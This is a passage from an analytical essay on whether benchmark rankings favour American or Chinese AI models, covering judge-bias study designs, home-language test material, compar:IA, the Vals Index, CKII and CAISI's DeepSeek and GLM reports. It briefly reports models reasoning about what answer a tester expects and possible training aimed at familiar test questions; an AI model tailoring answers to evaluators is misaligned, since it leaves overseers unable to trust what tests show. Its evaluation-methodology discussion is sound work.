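The panel in Awuni and colleagues is better balanced, with two American families (Llama and Gemma) and two Chinese ones (Qwen and Yi). One could remove each judge's and each candidate's average, then compare same-country judge-candidate pairs with cross-country ones. But four families can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so the national division would show the strongest preference one time in three by chance alone, however many requests the models answered.

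### The smallest study that could answer it

Adding developers from each country would do more to make a study decisive than adding questions. The table shows how often the split by country would, by chance alone, be the strongest of all possible splits of the developers into two equal groups.

| Developers per country | Possible divisions | Chance that the national one is strongest |
|---|---|---|
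| 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 3 | 10 | 10% |
| 4 | 35 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 126 | 0.8% |

To meet the usual 5% standard, a study needs at least four American and four Chinese developers, with one model from each. The eight models would all answer the same questions, and each would then score the other seven models' answers without knowing who wrote them. Random error aside, the score that judge j gives candidate c is

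P(j,c) = μ + a_j + b_c + κ × (1 if they share a country, otherwise 0)

As before, a_j is the judge's generosity and b_c is the candidate's quality. The new term κ is the extra credit for a compatriot from a different company. To estimate it, one subtracts one average from another:

κ = (average score for same-country pairs) − (average score for cross-country pairs)

There are 24 same-country pairs and 32 cross-country pairs. Each model judges three models from its own country and four from the other, and the same seven models judge it. Differences in judges' generosity and in models' quality therefore affect both averages equally and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If same-country pairs averaged 7.4 out of 10 and cross-country pairs 7.2, κ would be 0.2. The calculation must exclude the models' scores for their own answers, or self-preference would count as national preference.

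This test would be quick to run. With 200 questions it would produce 11,200 scores, about a fifth of the number that Margalit and colleagues collected in 3.9 hours of judging with hidden names and shuffled answers. Suitable models exist, since Guey and colleagues used models from five Chinese and four American developers. Adding a fifth American developer would make the test considerably more sensitive, because with five per country the national division could rank as low as sixth among the 126 possible divisions and still meet the 5% standard, whereas with four per country it has to come first.

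The questions should be balanced by country in the same way as the judges. In *Agents-as-Peers*, where the models wrote the questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own questions than on the other models' questions, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower on its own. People from both countries could instead write equal numbers of questions. Each question should be asked in both English and Chinese, with separate results for political subjects, where regulation is most likely to matter.

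Because κ averages the American and Chinese judges' biases, it cannot show which side is biased. To find out, the study would also need human graders who don't know which model wrote each answer, or questions with answer keys.

Distillation could also hide a national preference. If American judges overrated Chinese models trained on American answers, this could cancel out a real preference for American models and bring κ close to zero. The researchers could check for this by measuring how predictable each answer is to each judge. This would require the judge's token probabilities, which are easiest to get from open-weight models.

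## National languages, subjects and voters in a test

A grader with no national preference can still produce a ranking that favours home models, because the questions or the voters may all come from one country. People who object to such rankings usually argue in three steps:

1. The test uses home material, such as the national language, the school curriculum, the country's laws or its voters.
2. Home models do better on this material than on other material.
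3. Therefore, the ranking is biased towards home models.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. Brazil's bar exam is in Portuguese and covers Brazilian law, so Brazilian lawyers would surely beat Canadian ones at it. Nobody thinks this is unfair, because the exam decides who may practise law in Brazil. Using the results to rank the world's lawyers would be unfair.

The argument also requires that the ranking be meant to measure something broader than the home material. If it is, the ranking favours home models even when every grader is fair. The home models' advantage is what users need to know about if the test is meant to cover only the home material.

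### How far home material can shift a lead

Suppose a Chinese model leads an American one by H points on Chinese material and by R points on everything else, where a negative number means that it trails. Let t be the share of Chinese material in the test, and c the share it ought to have, given what the ranking claims to measure. The test then shows a lead of tH + (1 − t)R, but the claim is about a lead of cH + (1 − c)R. Subtracting the second from the first gives

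distortion = (t − c)(H − R)

Suppose H is 2, R is −6 and the whole test is Chinese, so t = 1. If the evaluator claims to measure work in Chinese, c is also 1 and there is no distortion. If the evaluator claims to measure general ability, and Chinese material should make up a fifth of such a test, c is 0.2 and the distortion is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 points. The Chinese model's published lead of 2 points should then have been a deficit of 4.4 points.

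A test with no Chinese material also mismeasures general ability, though by less. With t = 0, it understates the Chinese model's ability by 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points. Readers may be slower to notice this error because few people think of an English-language test as national.

Nobody has settled how much of "general ability" should be Chinese, so c is partly a matter of opinion. H and R are easier to measure. The second step of the argument is true only if H is larger than R, and sometimes it isn't.

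### Tests built for Chinese users

C-Eval, a 2023 benchmark of Chinese exam questions, was designed to measure knowledge and reasoning in a Chinese context and to help developers serve Chinese users. Its multiple-choice questions cover 52 subjects and range from middle-school to professional exams. A translated American test would have contained very little Chinese law or history. In the first published results, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only model to average more than 60%.

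GPT-4, an American model, ranked first on Chinese exams, so using a country's own material in a test doesn't guarantee that its models will come first. This result doesn't refute the second step, since GPT-4 may have led by even more in English.

Another reason SuperCLUE's makers wanted a new test was that multiple-choice accuracy, in their view, revealed too little about how well a model serves real users. They added open-ended questions and users' votes. SuperCLUE calls itself an independent third party. The Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured* describes its October 2024 report, in which OpenAI's o1-preview led the science and technology tasks with 86.07 points out of 100. On the humanities tasks, the best OpenAI model scored 77.10 and the best Chinese models scored 76.96.

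Chinese models may have caught up in the humanities because those tasks depend more on Chinese language and culture. But o1-preview was also unusually good at multi-step reasoning, which would widen the gap in science in any language. Separating these explanations requires results from the same evaluator in two languages.

### The Hong Kong rankings

Li, Jiang and Liu (2025), in *AI Development and Innovation*, provide such results for models released up to early 2024. They point out that platforms like SuperCLUE usually rank models within a single language, which makes it hard to compare countries. Their group, based at the University of Hong Kong and Xi'an Jiaotong University, therefore tested American and Chinese models in English and Chinese.

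In English, GPT-4 Turbo came first of 16 models, and the best Chinese model, Baidu's Ernie-Bot 4, came fifth. In Chinese, Ernie-Bot 4 came first of 14 and GPT-4 Turbo second. The same researchers ran both tests with the same scoring formula, so the researchers' origin can't explain the change in order. For these two models, H was clearly larger than R.

Ernie-Bot 4's advantage came mainly from knowledge of school and university subjects. GPT-4 Turbo was still the best at using Chinese, and GPT models took the top three places in harder language tasks such as role-playing. GPT-4 scored 46.5% on university-level mathematics questions written in Chinese, higher than every Chinese model. Writing questions in Chinese was evidently not enough to put Chinese models ahead.

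The two tests differed in more than language. The English subject questions came mostly from American school assessments and universities, and the Chinese ones mostly from Chinese entrance exams and universities. Twelve native-level English speakers graded the open-ended answers in English, and 15 native Chinese speakers graded those in Chinese. The Chinese test also replaced Meta's Llama 2 with a Chinese-enhanced version from Baidu, the maker of Ernie-Bot. To isolate the effect of language, the group would have had to translate each test's questions into the other language and test the same models on both versions.

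The group's best-known ranking tests models only in Chinese. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese-language Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) scored 93 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (Auto) scored 91.5, ahead of 34 other models. The researchers wrote or heavily adapted 90% of the questions and took the rest from China's university entrance exam and international benchmarks.

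Each overall score is the average of the scores for basic logic and reasoning in context. Doubao led GPT-5 by one point in logic and two in context. Most of the lead in context came from common-sense questions, on which Doubao scored 97 and GPT-5 scored 88.

Two American models, OpenAI's older GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 98 on the common-sense questions, a score that only one Chinese model equalled. These questions are a natural place to look for a home advantage. One sample question asks what to call your mother's sister's husband's son's elder brother's mother, and Chinese has separate words for many relatives that English lumps together.

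A better explanation is the mode GPT-5 ran in. Automatic mode selects whether the model reasons at length, and Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-5 sometimes answered difficult questions without doing so and got them wrong. The same group's *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues), which uses pictures as well as text, scores GPT-5 at 91 in thinking mode and 85 in automatic mode, the same as Doubao (Thinking). A six-point difference could easily reverse a 1.5-point lead, although the effect may be smaller on text questions.

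Grading could also have affected such a small lead. Thirty-eight postgraduate researchers from leading Chinese universities scored the answers for accuracy, logical coherence and conciseness. The report describes a standard scoring protocol but doesn't mention hiding the models' names from the graders.

The group limited its claim to a Chinese-language context. In the University of Hong Kong's *港大經管學院發佈中文語境下AI「最強大腦」評測* (2025), the press release for the ranking, lead researcher Zhenhui Jiang describes reasoning as closely tied to culture and language and says the aim was to find the "strongest brain" in that context. This test is relevant to a company whose staff work in Chinese. The report itself goes a little further and takes the results as evidence of the progress of Chinese AI generally. When the group moved on to harder problems, also in Chinese, it found that American models had a clear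 advantage.

### French voters and a French model

A benchmark can also draw its voters from its home country. France's compar:IA works much like Arena and also hides the models' names until after the vote. Visitors can continue the conversation before choosing a winner and can react to single messages. Termignon and colleagues, who run the site, combine the votes and reactions in a Bradley-Terry model to produce a ranking. About 89% of the requests are in French and 9% in English.

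The French government published the first ranking in November 2025, with a French model, Mistral Medium 3.1, at the top. According to the French AI school aivancity, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash came next, followed by models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. An open-weight OpenAI model came seventh, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't in the top ten.

aivancity objects that voters reward fluent, friendly writing and don't check facts, and that models trained on a lot of French have an advantage. The school also promotes its own rankings, which it calls the most "unbiased" in the French-speaking market, so it has an interest in the matter. Still, the first objection is plausible. Gemini 2.0 Flash was a fast, inexpensive model and already old by late 2025, yet it finished well above Claude Sonnet 4.5. Voters seem to have been looking for something other than the ability to solve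 hard problems.

Voters didn't see Mistral's name, so the name could not have influenced their votes. Mistral may have won because its French was better, which would be a real advantage for French users. It may also have won for reasons unconnected with France, if voters simply liked a certain style of answer, such as one of a convenient length. Its first place is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

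The published votes would allow a partial test. If Mistral's lead comes from its French, the lead should shrink when visitors to the site write in English. The more than 34,000 English requests may provide enough votes to check this, but people who write to a French government site in English probably differ from its other visitors in many ways.

Termignon and colleagues are more cautious than the headlines about Mistral's victory. They warn that the mix of requests, the kind of people who visit and visitors' self-selection all influence the ranking. Schools and universities use the site widely, and almost a third of requests concern science, technology or education. The team regards the ranking as exploratory and educational, not as a formal benchmark. They update it every week, so the November order applies only to the models and votes of that time.

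Someone choosing a chatbot for a French school may find compar:IA more relevant than the American Arena, but the compar:IA ranking is poor evidence that Mistral made the world's best model in 2025.

### American tax law and Chinese offices

Evaluators can also base a test's weights on one country's economy. The *Vals Index* (2026), from the American testing company Vals AI, combines eight benchmarks of professional work in four sectors and weights each sector by its share of US GDP. The shares are 8.0% for finance, 5.6% for coding (based on the whole information sector), 1.2% for legal services and 0.5% for tax work. Finance therefore makes up 52% of the index and tax only 3%. Vals AI says that the index is designed to reflect the potential impact of AI on the US economy, and calls the weighting "a vast oversimplification".

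The Chinese Knowledge Work Intelligence Index (CKII) is China's rival to the Vals Index. The company behind it, Zhineng Zhishi, runs a network of more than 100,000 experts who design tasks, label data and evaluate models. In early December 2026, the two indexes ranked two Chinese models in opposite order. Alibaba's Qwen 4 Max led Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro by 61.66 to 60.88 on the Vals Index, while Kimi led Qwen by 49.93 to 44.58 on CKII.

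The CKII figures come from a promotional NetEase article, *中国AI被美国榜单坑惨了！换张中国考卷，千问、Kimi排名当场反转* (2026), whose title means roughly that American rankings have done Chinese AI a great disservice. The article presents the reversal as a sign that American standards have long misjudged Chinese models. But both models are Chinese, so the reversal can't show that either index favours its own country's models. That would require comparing American and Chinese models on both indexes.

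The component scores show why Qwen leads the Vals Index. Each figure below for finance, coding and legal work is the average of that sector's two or three benchmarks.

| Sector | Weight | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Qwen 4 Max | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 52.3% | 73.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 65.8 |
| Coding | 36.6% | 78.2 | 75.1 | 59.9 | 64.9 |
| Legal | 7.8% | 25.6 | 29.6 | 31.3 | 24.6 |
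| Tax | 3.3% | 32.1 | 24.3 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Vals Index | 100% | 70.1 | 66.4 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

Kimi is better at coding and Qwen at everything else. If coding had a weight of 8.0 instead of 5.6, the two models would be almost exactly level. Vals AI also changed the list of sectors in 2026, removing law in May, bringing it back in August and adding tax in September. If the list included only finance and coding, at their current weights, Kimi would lead by 0.3 points.

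New weights alone probably can't produce the CKII result, though. Even if coding were the whole index, Kimi would lead by only 5.0 points, compared with 5.35 on CKII. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests the tasks or the grading also matter. NetEase confirms that the questions, source materials and weights all differ.

The article's argument about relevance is stronger. One finance question on the Vals Index is about Centene, an American health insurer. The model has to work out from two years of filings what share of premiums went on medical costs, and whether the company owes its customers a rebate. Translating the question into Chinese wouldn't make it useful to a Chinese life insurer, which has to follow Chinese limits on how much it can invest in shares. Accounting standards, tax authorities and courts also differ between the two countries. Manufacturing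 makes up 26.6% of China's economy and 10.5% of America's, but the Vals Index has no manufacturing sector.

The article makes a similar complaint about GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. OpenAI chose its nine industries by their contribution to US GDP. The tasks include stage lighting plans for a band touring the United States, and a score on that work is of little use to a factory owner in Suzhou.

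These are good reasons for a Chinese company to want a Chinese index, especially as Chinese businesses can't readily use the leading American models, but they aren't evidence that the Vals Index ranks Chinese models too low. If American material were holding those models back, they should trail most in tax and law, the most American subjects in the table. But Qwen beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 8 points on US corporate tax and by 6 on legal work, and trails it by 18 in coding, where national rules matter least. Qwen also beats GPT-6.2 Astra in every sector except coding.

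In the formula, H is smaller than R for Fable compared with Qwen, so giving American tax and law more weight would help Qwen, the Chinese model. The second step of the argument clearly fails in this case, although the comparison covers only one pair of models and a few benchmarks, and Kimi shows no such strength in law or tax.

### Political positions as a yardstick

Some evaluators measure how far a model agrees with a government. CAISI publishes a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. In late 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% when CAISI asked its questions in Chinese and 7% in English. The scores in Spanish and Arabic were lower still. CAISI had added questions since its earlier report on DeepSeek, so scores from the two reports aren't comparable.

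Vals AI has a similar measure, which it calls "pro-China lean". *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes how the company put hundreds of political questions to Chinese, American and other models in five language versions. Scores run from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, favours government authority, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective".

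A model's country of origin did not always predict its answers. GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered "Yes" when asked in English whether China violates human rights, and cited the United Nations among its sources. Some models from other countries occasionally repeated official Chinese positions. Most models were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, but the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Some also became less favourable if the instructions said that an American company was using them.

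When Ozerov required yes-or-no answers, some scores changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what answer the tester expected. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents usually lowered their scores.

Scores also depend heavily on how refusals are counted. Ozerov lets readers count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or leave it out. Suppose a model gives 36 pro-China answers and 24 critical ones, and refuses 40 questions. Its score is 0.12 if refusals count as 0, 0.52 if they count as +1, and 0.20 if they are left out. Most recent Chinese models rarely refuse, so the choice matters little for them, but DeepSeek's latest model often refuses.

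These scores openly reflect an American point of view. CAISI describes a model with a higher score as more censored, while a Chinese regulator might read the same score as compliance with the law. An American agency has good reason to want to know whether a model will repeat another government's positions to the agency's staff. The measure is relevant for that purpose, and it would be odd to call it biased because Chinese models score higher.

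Agreement with a government is misleading as a measure of a model's quality. It doesn't show whether the model can write software, and an evaluator who subtracted it from an overall score would lower the rank of Chinese models by design. The case for counting false statements against a model is stronger. If an official position is factually wrong, a model that repeats it has made a mistake by anyone's standard. Ozerov's questions include both factual and normative ones, and scoring the two separately would make it easier to tell an error from an unwelcome opinion.

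Both scales also measure agreement with only one government. An American model that repeated the US government's positions on every question could get an excellent score on either. A Chinese institute could as easily build the reverse of CAISI's score, and American models would presumably do badly on it. The study by Guey and colleagues instead used a scale from pro-China to pro-US, which can show bias in either direction.

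### AI judges in different languages

An evaluator who tests models in several languages often needs an AI judge that can read all those languages, but judges are more reliable in some languages than in others. In Yin's experiment, changing the language of the answers reversed more than a tenth of the verdicts. The evaluator may therefore find different rankings in English and Chinese even if each model is equally good in both languages.

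Suppose a model's answers really are better than a rival's in a share q of cases, and the judge picks the better answer with probability a. The judge will then report a win rate of

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Suppose the better model's true win rate, q, is 70% in both English and Chinese. If the judge is right 90% of the time in English, the measured win rate is 66%. If the same judge is right only 70% of the time in Chinese, the measured rate is 58%. The model's lead over 50% therefore appears to halve in Chinese, from 16 points to 8, only because the judge is less accurate.

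When a judge reads a language poorly, its random errors pull every comparison towards a tie. These errors don't favour either country, but they can hide a home advantage. A Chinese model that is much better in Chinese may look only slightly better to a judge that reads Chinese poorly. A judge's errors become origin bias only if more of them favour one side, for example because the judge can't tell fluent Chinese from a literal translation and so overrates foreign models.

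For widely used languages, the problem may be manageable. Li and colleagues had a specially trained GPT model compare Chinese answers in pairs, and it ranked the models in largely the same order as the human raters. But the study tested only one judge on one kind of task, and Chinese is among the languages with the most text to learn from. The team behind compar:IA is expanding to Denmark, where an AI judge would have much less text in the local language to learn from. Evaluators working in smaller languages should check the judge against native speakers in each language separately, because a judge that agrees with human raters in English may not do so in Danish.

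### Does the claim match the test?

A reader can check most national rankings by writing down which models the evaluator tested, on what tasks, in which language, and who did the grading. If the published claim is broader than that, it needs evidence from the part that wasn't tested.

SuperCLUE's October 2024 report claimed that "domestic open-source models are leading globally". Part of the evidence came from small models, which can run on devices such as phones. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese models with up to 10 billion parameters scored 7.14 points higher on average than foreign ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.61 points, and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 55.48. So Chinese developers made the better small models for Chinese-language tasks in late 2024, which would interest anyone making phones for the Chinese market. But a claim of global leadership also requires results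 in other languages.

Rankings in English need the same check. Vals AI describes its index as "a single measure of AI's potential economic impact" and then specifies the US economy. The index's four sectors make up about 15% of that economy, and its legal and tax questions follow American rules. Coming first on American tax questions can't show that a model is the best in the world at tax work, any more than coming first on Chinese tax questions could.

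## Developers and governments as examiners

Developers and governments publish many of the most quoted comparisons between American and Chinese models, and both have a stake in the result. Either can skew a ranking even when the grading is unbiased. For example, nobody has shown a fault in either side's grading in the dispute over whether DeepSeek V4 Pro was two or eight months behind the leading American models.

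### Kimi K3 on its maker's tests

In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 with results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. So on most of the benchmarks Moonshot published, its own model did not beat Fable 5, the strongest American model.

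Some outside results supported Moonshot's claim about Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 finished ahead of Opus in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and it beat even Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of web page design. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines several benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index", ranked Kimi K3 third, within three points of Fable 5.

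Other outside results were much weaker. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. It also trailed on cybersecurity in the joint British and American test. Moonshot's list had no cybersecurity benchmark and, in scaling01's view, no serious mathematics benchmark. The list had 12 benchmarks for vision, 12 for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), 8 for programming and 3 for knowledge and reasoning. Even if every score on it is accurate, the list is poor evidence that Kimi K3 is better than Opus 4.8 in general.

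A count such as 30 out of 35 also depends on which results a developer leaves out. Suppose two equally good models each win 30 of 60 tests. If one model's developer publishes all 30 wins but only five of the losses, it can truthfully report that its model won 30 out of 35. There is no evidence that Moonshot did this. Readers could rule it out only if developers named their tests before running them.

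### Selecting among versions, doses and rivals

Developers can also select among versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each get a rating with a standard error of five points, the highest rating will be about ten points too high on average, by luck alone. A ten-point difference can move a model several places near the top of Arena's list. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete with Meta's, so they had a commercial interest too.

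Meta also entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned to please voters. It reached second place, while the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Arena responded by tightening its policies so that others could test the models on its list. This makes it harder to enter one model and release another, but developers can still gain an advantage by trying many versions in private and releasing the one with the luckiest score.

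Medical researchers have known about this kind of selection for longer. In 2006 Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. When a drug company had paid for the trial, the overall result favoured its own drug 90% of the time. The review's title begins "Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine", and quetiapine beat olanzapine when its maker paid. Possible causes included the dose of the rival drug, the choice of patients and the way the companies reported results, any of which could favour the sponsor even if doctors assessed every patient fairly.

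AI developers choose rivals and settings in much the same way, but their tests don't always put their own models first. When OpenAI published GDPval, its test of professional work, in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest. Human experts rated about 48% of its work as good as or better than a professional's, compared with about 39% for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI also developed SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience, a test of scientific reasoning. When CAISI ran both in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 90% and 83%, compared with 81% and 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

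A developer makes its test more credible by publishing results in which a rival wins, but it can still decide what the test covers. These examples show that writing a test doesn't guarantee first place on it, but they don't establish that OpenAI's choices are neutral.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests

CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is detailed enough to show why CAISI and DeepSeek disagree. The table lists CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and two American models.

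| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |
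| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench | Programming | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by an average of 4 points on the first six tests and about 35 on the last three. V4 Pro leads Opus 4.6 by an average of 0.7 points on the first six but trails it by about 16 on the last three.

Opus 4.6 was about two months old at the time, and DeepSeek's own figures had suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable. CAISI's results on the first six tests are consistent with that. CAISI's table therefore contains evidence for both the two-month lag and a much longer one, and the dispute is largely about how much the last three tests should count.

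On CAISI's capability scale, where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

The scores in the table suggest smaller ratios. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5's overall odds of success are about 2.4 (71/29), only about five times V4 Pro's odds of about 0.47 (32/68). One reason is that the ratio of 12.5 applies to a single task, while a test mixes easy and hard ones.

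Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, and V4 Pro's chances of solving them are 98%, 50% and 2%, giving it an expected score of 50%. A model with 12.5 times the odds on every task will have chances of 99.8%, 92.6% and 20.3%, and an expected score of 71%. Its overall odds are only 2.4 times as high. A large difference in capability can therefore look modest in percentage points, even when neither model is close to full marks.

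### Why the lead is so uneven

The mathematics tests were too easy to separate the models. V4 Pro scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, so no rival could lead it by more than four points. GPQA-Diamond left only slightly more room. SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience still had room for higher scores, since Mythos Preview later beat GPT-5.5 on both. Ceiling effects explain four of the six small gaps well, but they explain the gaps on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience less well.

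DeepSeek may also have chosen benchmarks that suited V4 Pro. Its technical report featured none of the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst. But DeepSeek couldn't have run PortBench, because CAISI built that test and keeps it private. The ARC Prize Foundation likewise withholds the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, although a few outside parties may have seen it. DeepSeek could, however, have reported results on a public cybersecurity test.

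Another possible explanation is that V4 Pro does better on public tests than private ones, because of contamination or training aimed at familiar kinds of question. CAISI calls only two tests in the suite held-out, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. But V4 Pro's largest deficit, based on a partly estimated score, is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which comes from a public platform and which CAISI describes as a public benchmark in its July report. Private questions therefore can't be the whole explanation.

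The July report also allows a broader comparison of public and private programming tests. These are CAISI's scores for five models.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | −3.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | −9.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | −26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | −29.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | −33.6 |

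The two Chinese models lose the most, but Opus 4.8 loses nearly as much as V4 Pro. If a large difference proved contamination, Opus would be contaminated too. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a whole program in another programming language, while SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can fix a reported fault, so a model can do better on one than the other without contamination.

Scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, give another hint of contamination. The 2024 problems have had more time than the 2025 ones to enter models' training data. Chinese models' scores fell by 21% from the 2024 problems to the 2025 ones, while Western models' scores fell by 10%. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.09, so if the groups were alike, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eleven. Weaker models may also lose more when a competition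 gets harder. The result is compatible with more contamination in Chinese models but is too weak to establish it.

CAISI's choices also affected the size of the gap. A plain average of the nine leads over V4 Pro is 14.4 points. If each of the five domains counts equally, as in CAISI's estimate, the average rises to 20.0, because cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have one test each and mathematics has three. CAISI doesn't average percentages in this way, but the calculation shows that its weighting widens the gap. The weighting is easy to defend, because three competitions in school mathematics measure nearly the same thing, and counting each fully would give DeepSeek credit for it three times.

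CAISI's token limits may also have helped the American models. Every model had the same budget for each task, which was one million tokens on CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, with text the model read counting for less than text it wrote. An equal spending limit would have been just as even-handed and would have suited V4 Pro much better. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task on its index at $0.04 for V4 Pro and $0.99 for GPT-5.5. At those rates, a user could have run V4 Pro about 25 times for the cost of one GPT-5.5 attempt and kept the best result, at least on tasks where success is easy to check.

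These explanations can all be partly true. Scores near the maximum hide differences between models on the easier tests, DeepSeek had a strong incentive to report those tests, and CAISI's weights give the harder ones more influence. All of this could be true even if every answer was marked fairly.

### How far CAISI's safeguards go

CAISI took several steps that would make it harder to handicap V4 Pro. It set its benchmark suite in advance, reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score, and ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, including maximum reasoning effort.

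Reproducing a published score works well for finding hosting faults. It is a weaker check on tests in which a model uses tools, because GPQA-Diamond has only multiple-choice questions. CAISI ran its agent tests with one standard scaffold for all models. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold can move a score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15%, and that it tends to affect weaker models most. A poor fit with the scaffold might therefore explain part of V4 Pro's deficits of 34 and 39 points, though hardly all of either. V4 Pro also trailed by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI doesn't list among the tests that used the scaffold.

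The choice of comparison models matters most when an evaluator looks at cost. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI's rule selects the American model that competes best on price, so a comparison with a leading American model would probably have made V4 Pro look far cheaper. However, a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model would choose in much the same way as CAISI.

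The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The public record supports this suspicion. The White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. When CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". An agency with this mandate could give a biased overall picture by choosing which models to write about, even if every report were accurate.

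The Decoder also contrasts CAISI's chart, where the American lead widens, with the Artificial Analysis index, where it was fairly steady at the time. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because CAISI's text puts the lead at roughly eight months and doesn't claim that it is growing. The different trends don't show bias either, since the two evaluators use different tests.

Some of CAISI's findings did not favor American models. In September 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Eight months later it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was usually cheaper. An office that reported only what its minister wanted to hear would probably have left out the second result, though its inclusion doesn't show that CAISI chose its tests neutrally.

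### GLM-5.2 and the cost of changing the test

Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Z.ai had not published its own results for cybersecurity, attacks on agents or safeguards against misuse.

GLM-5.2's results followed the same pattern as V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by an average of about 3 points on the six tests where it had led V4 Pro by 4. On PortBench and two cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.5's average lead was 29 points. GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 on GPQA-Diamond and two of the three mathematics tests. A developer who reported only those three tests could use CAISI's own numbers to claim that its model had passed Opus 4.8.

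CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt written by Z.ai, and reports that scores were 5–10% lower without it. On tests where every leading model scores above 95%, a difference of that size would determine their ranking.

CAISI also ran the capability tests on the American models GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. The public versions have these safeguards on. The method is reasonable for measuring what American laboratories can build, but it probably overstates the American lead for a customer choosing a model for security work, who would meet refusals that the test avoided. GLM-5.2 never refused on a set of ten exploit-writing tasks.

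GLM-5.2 matched an American model about six months old, while V4 Pro had matched one eight months old. The two Chinese models got almost the same scores, even though the shorter gap looks like progress. They were within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests that both took. The exception was CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%.

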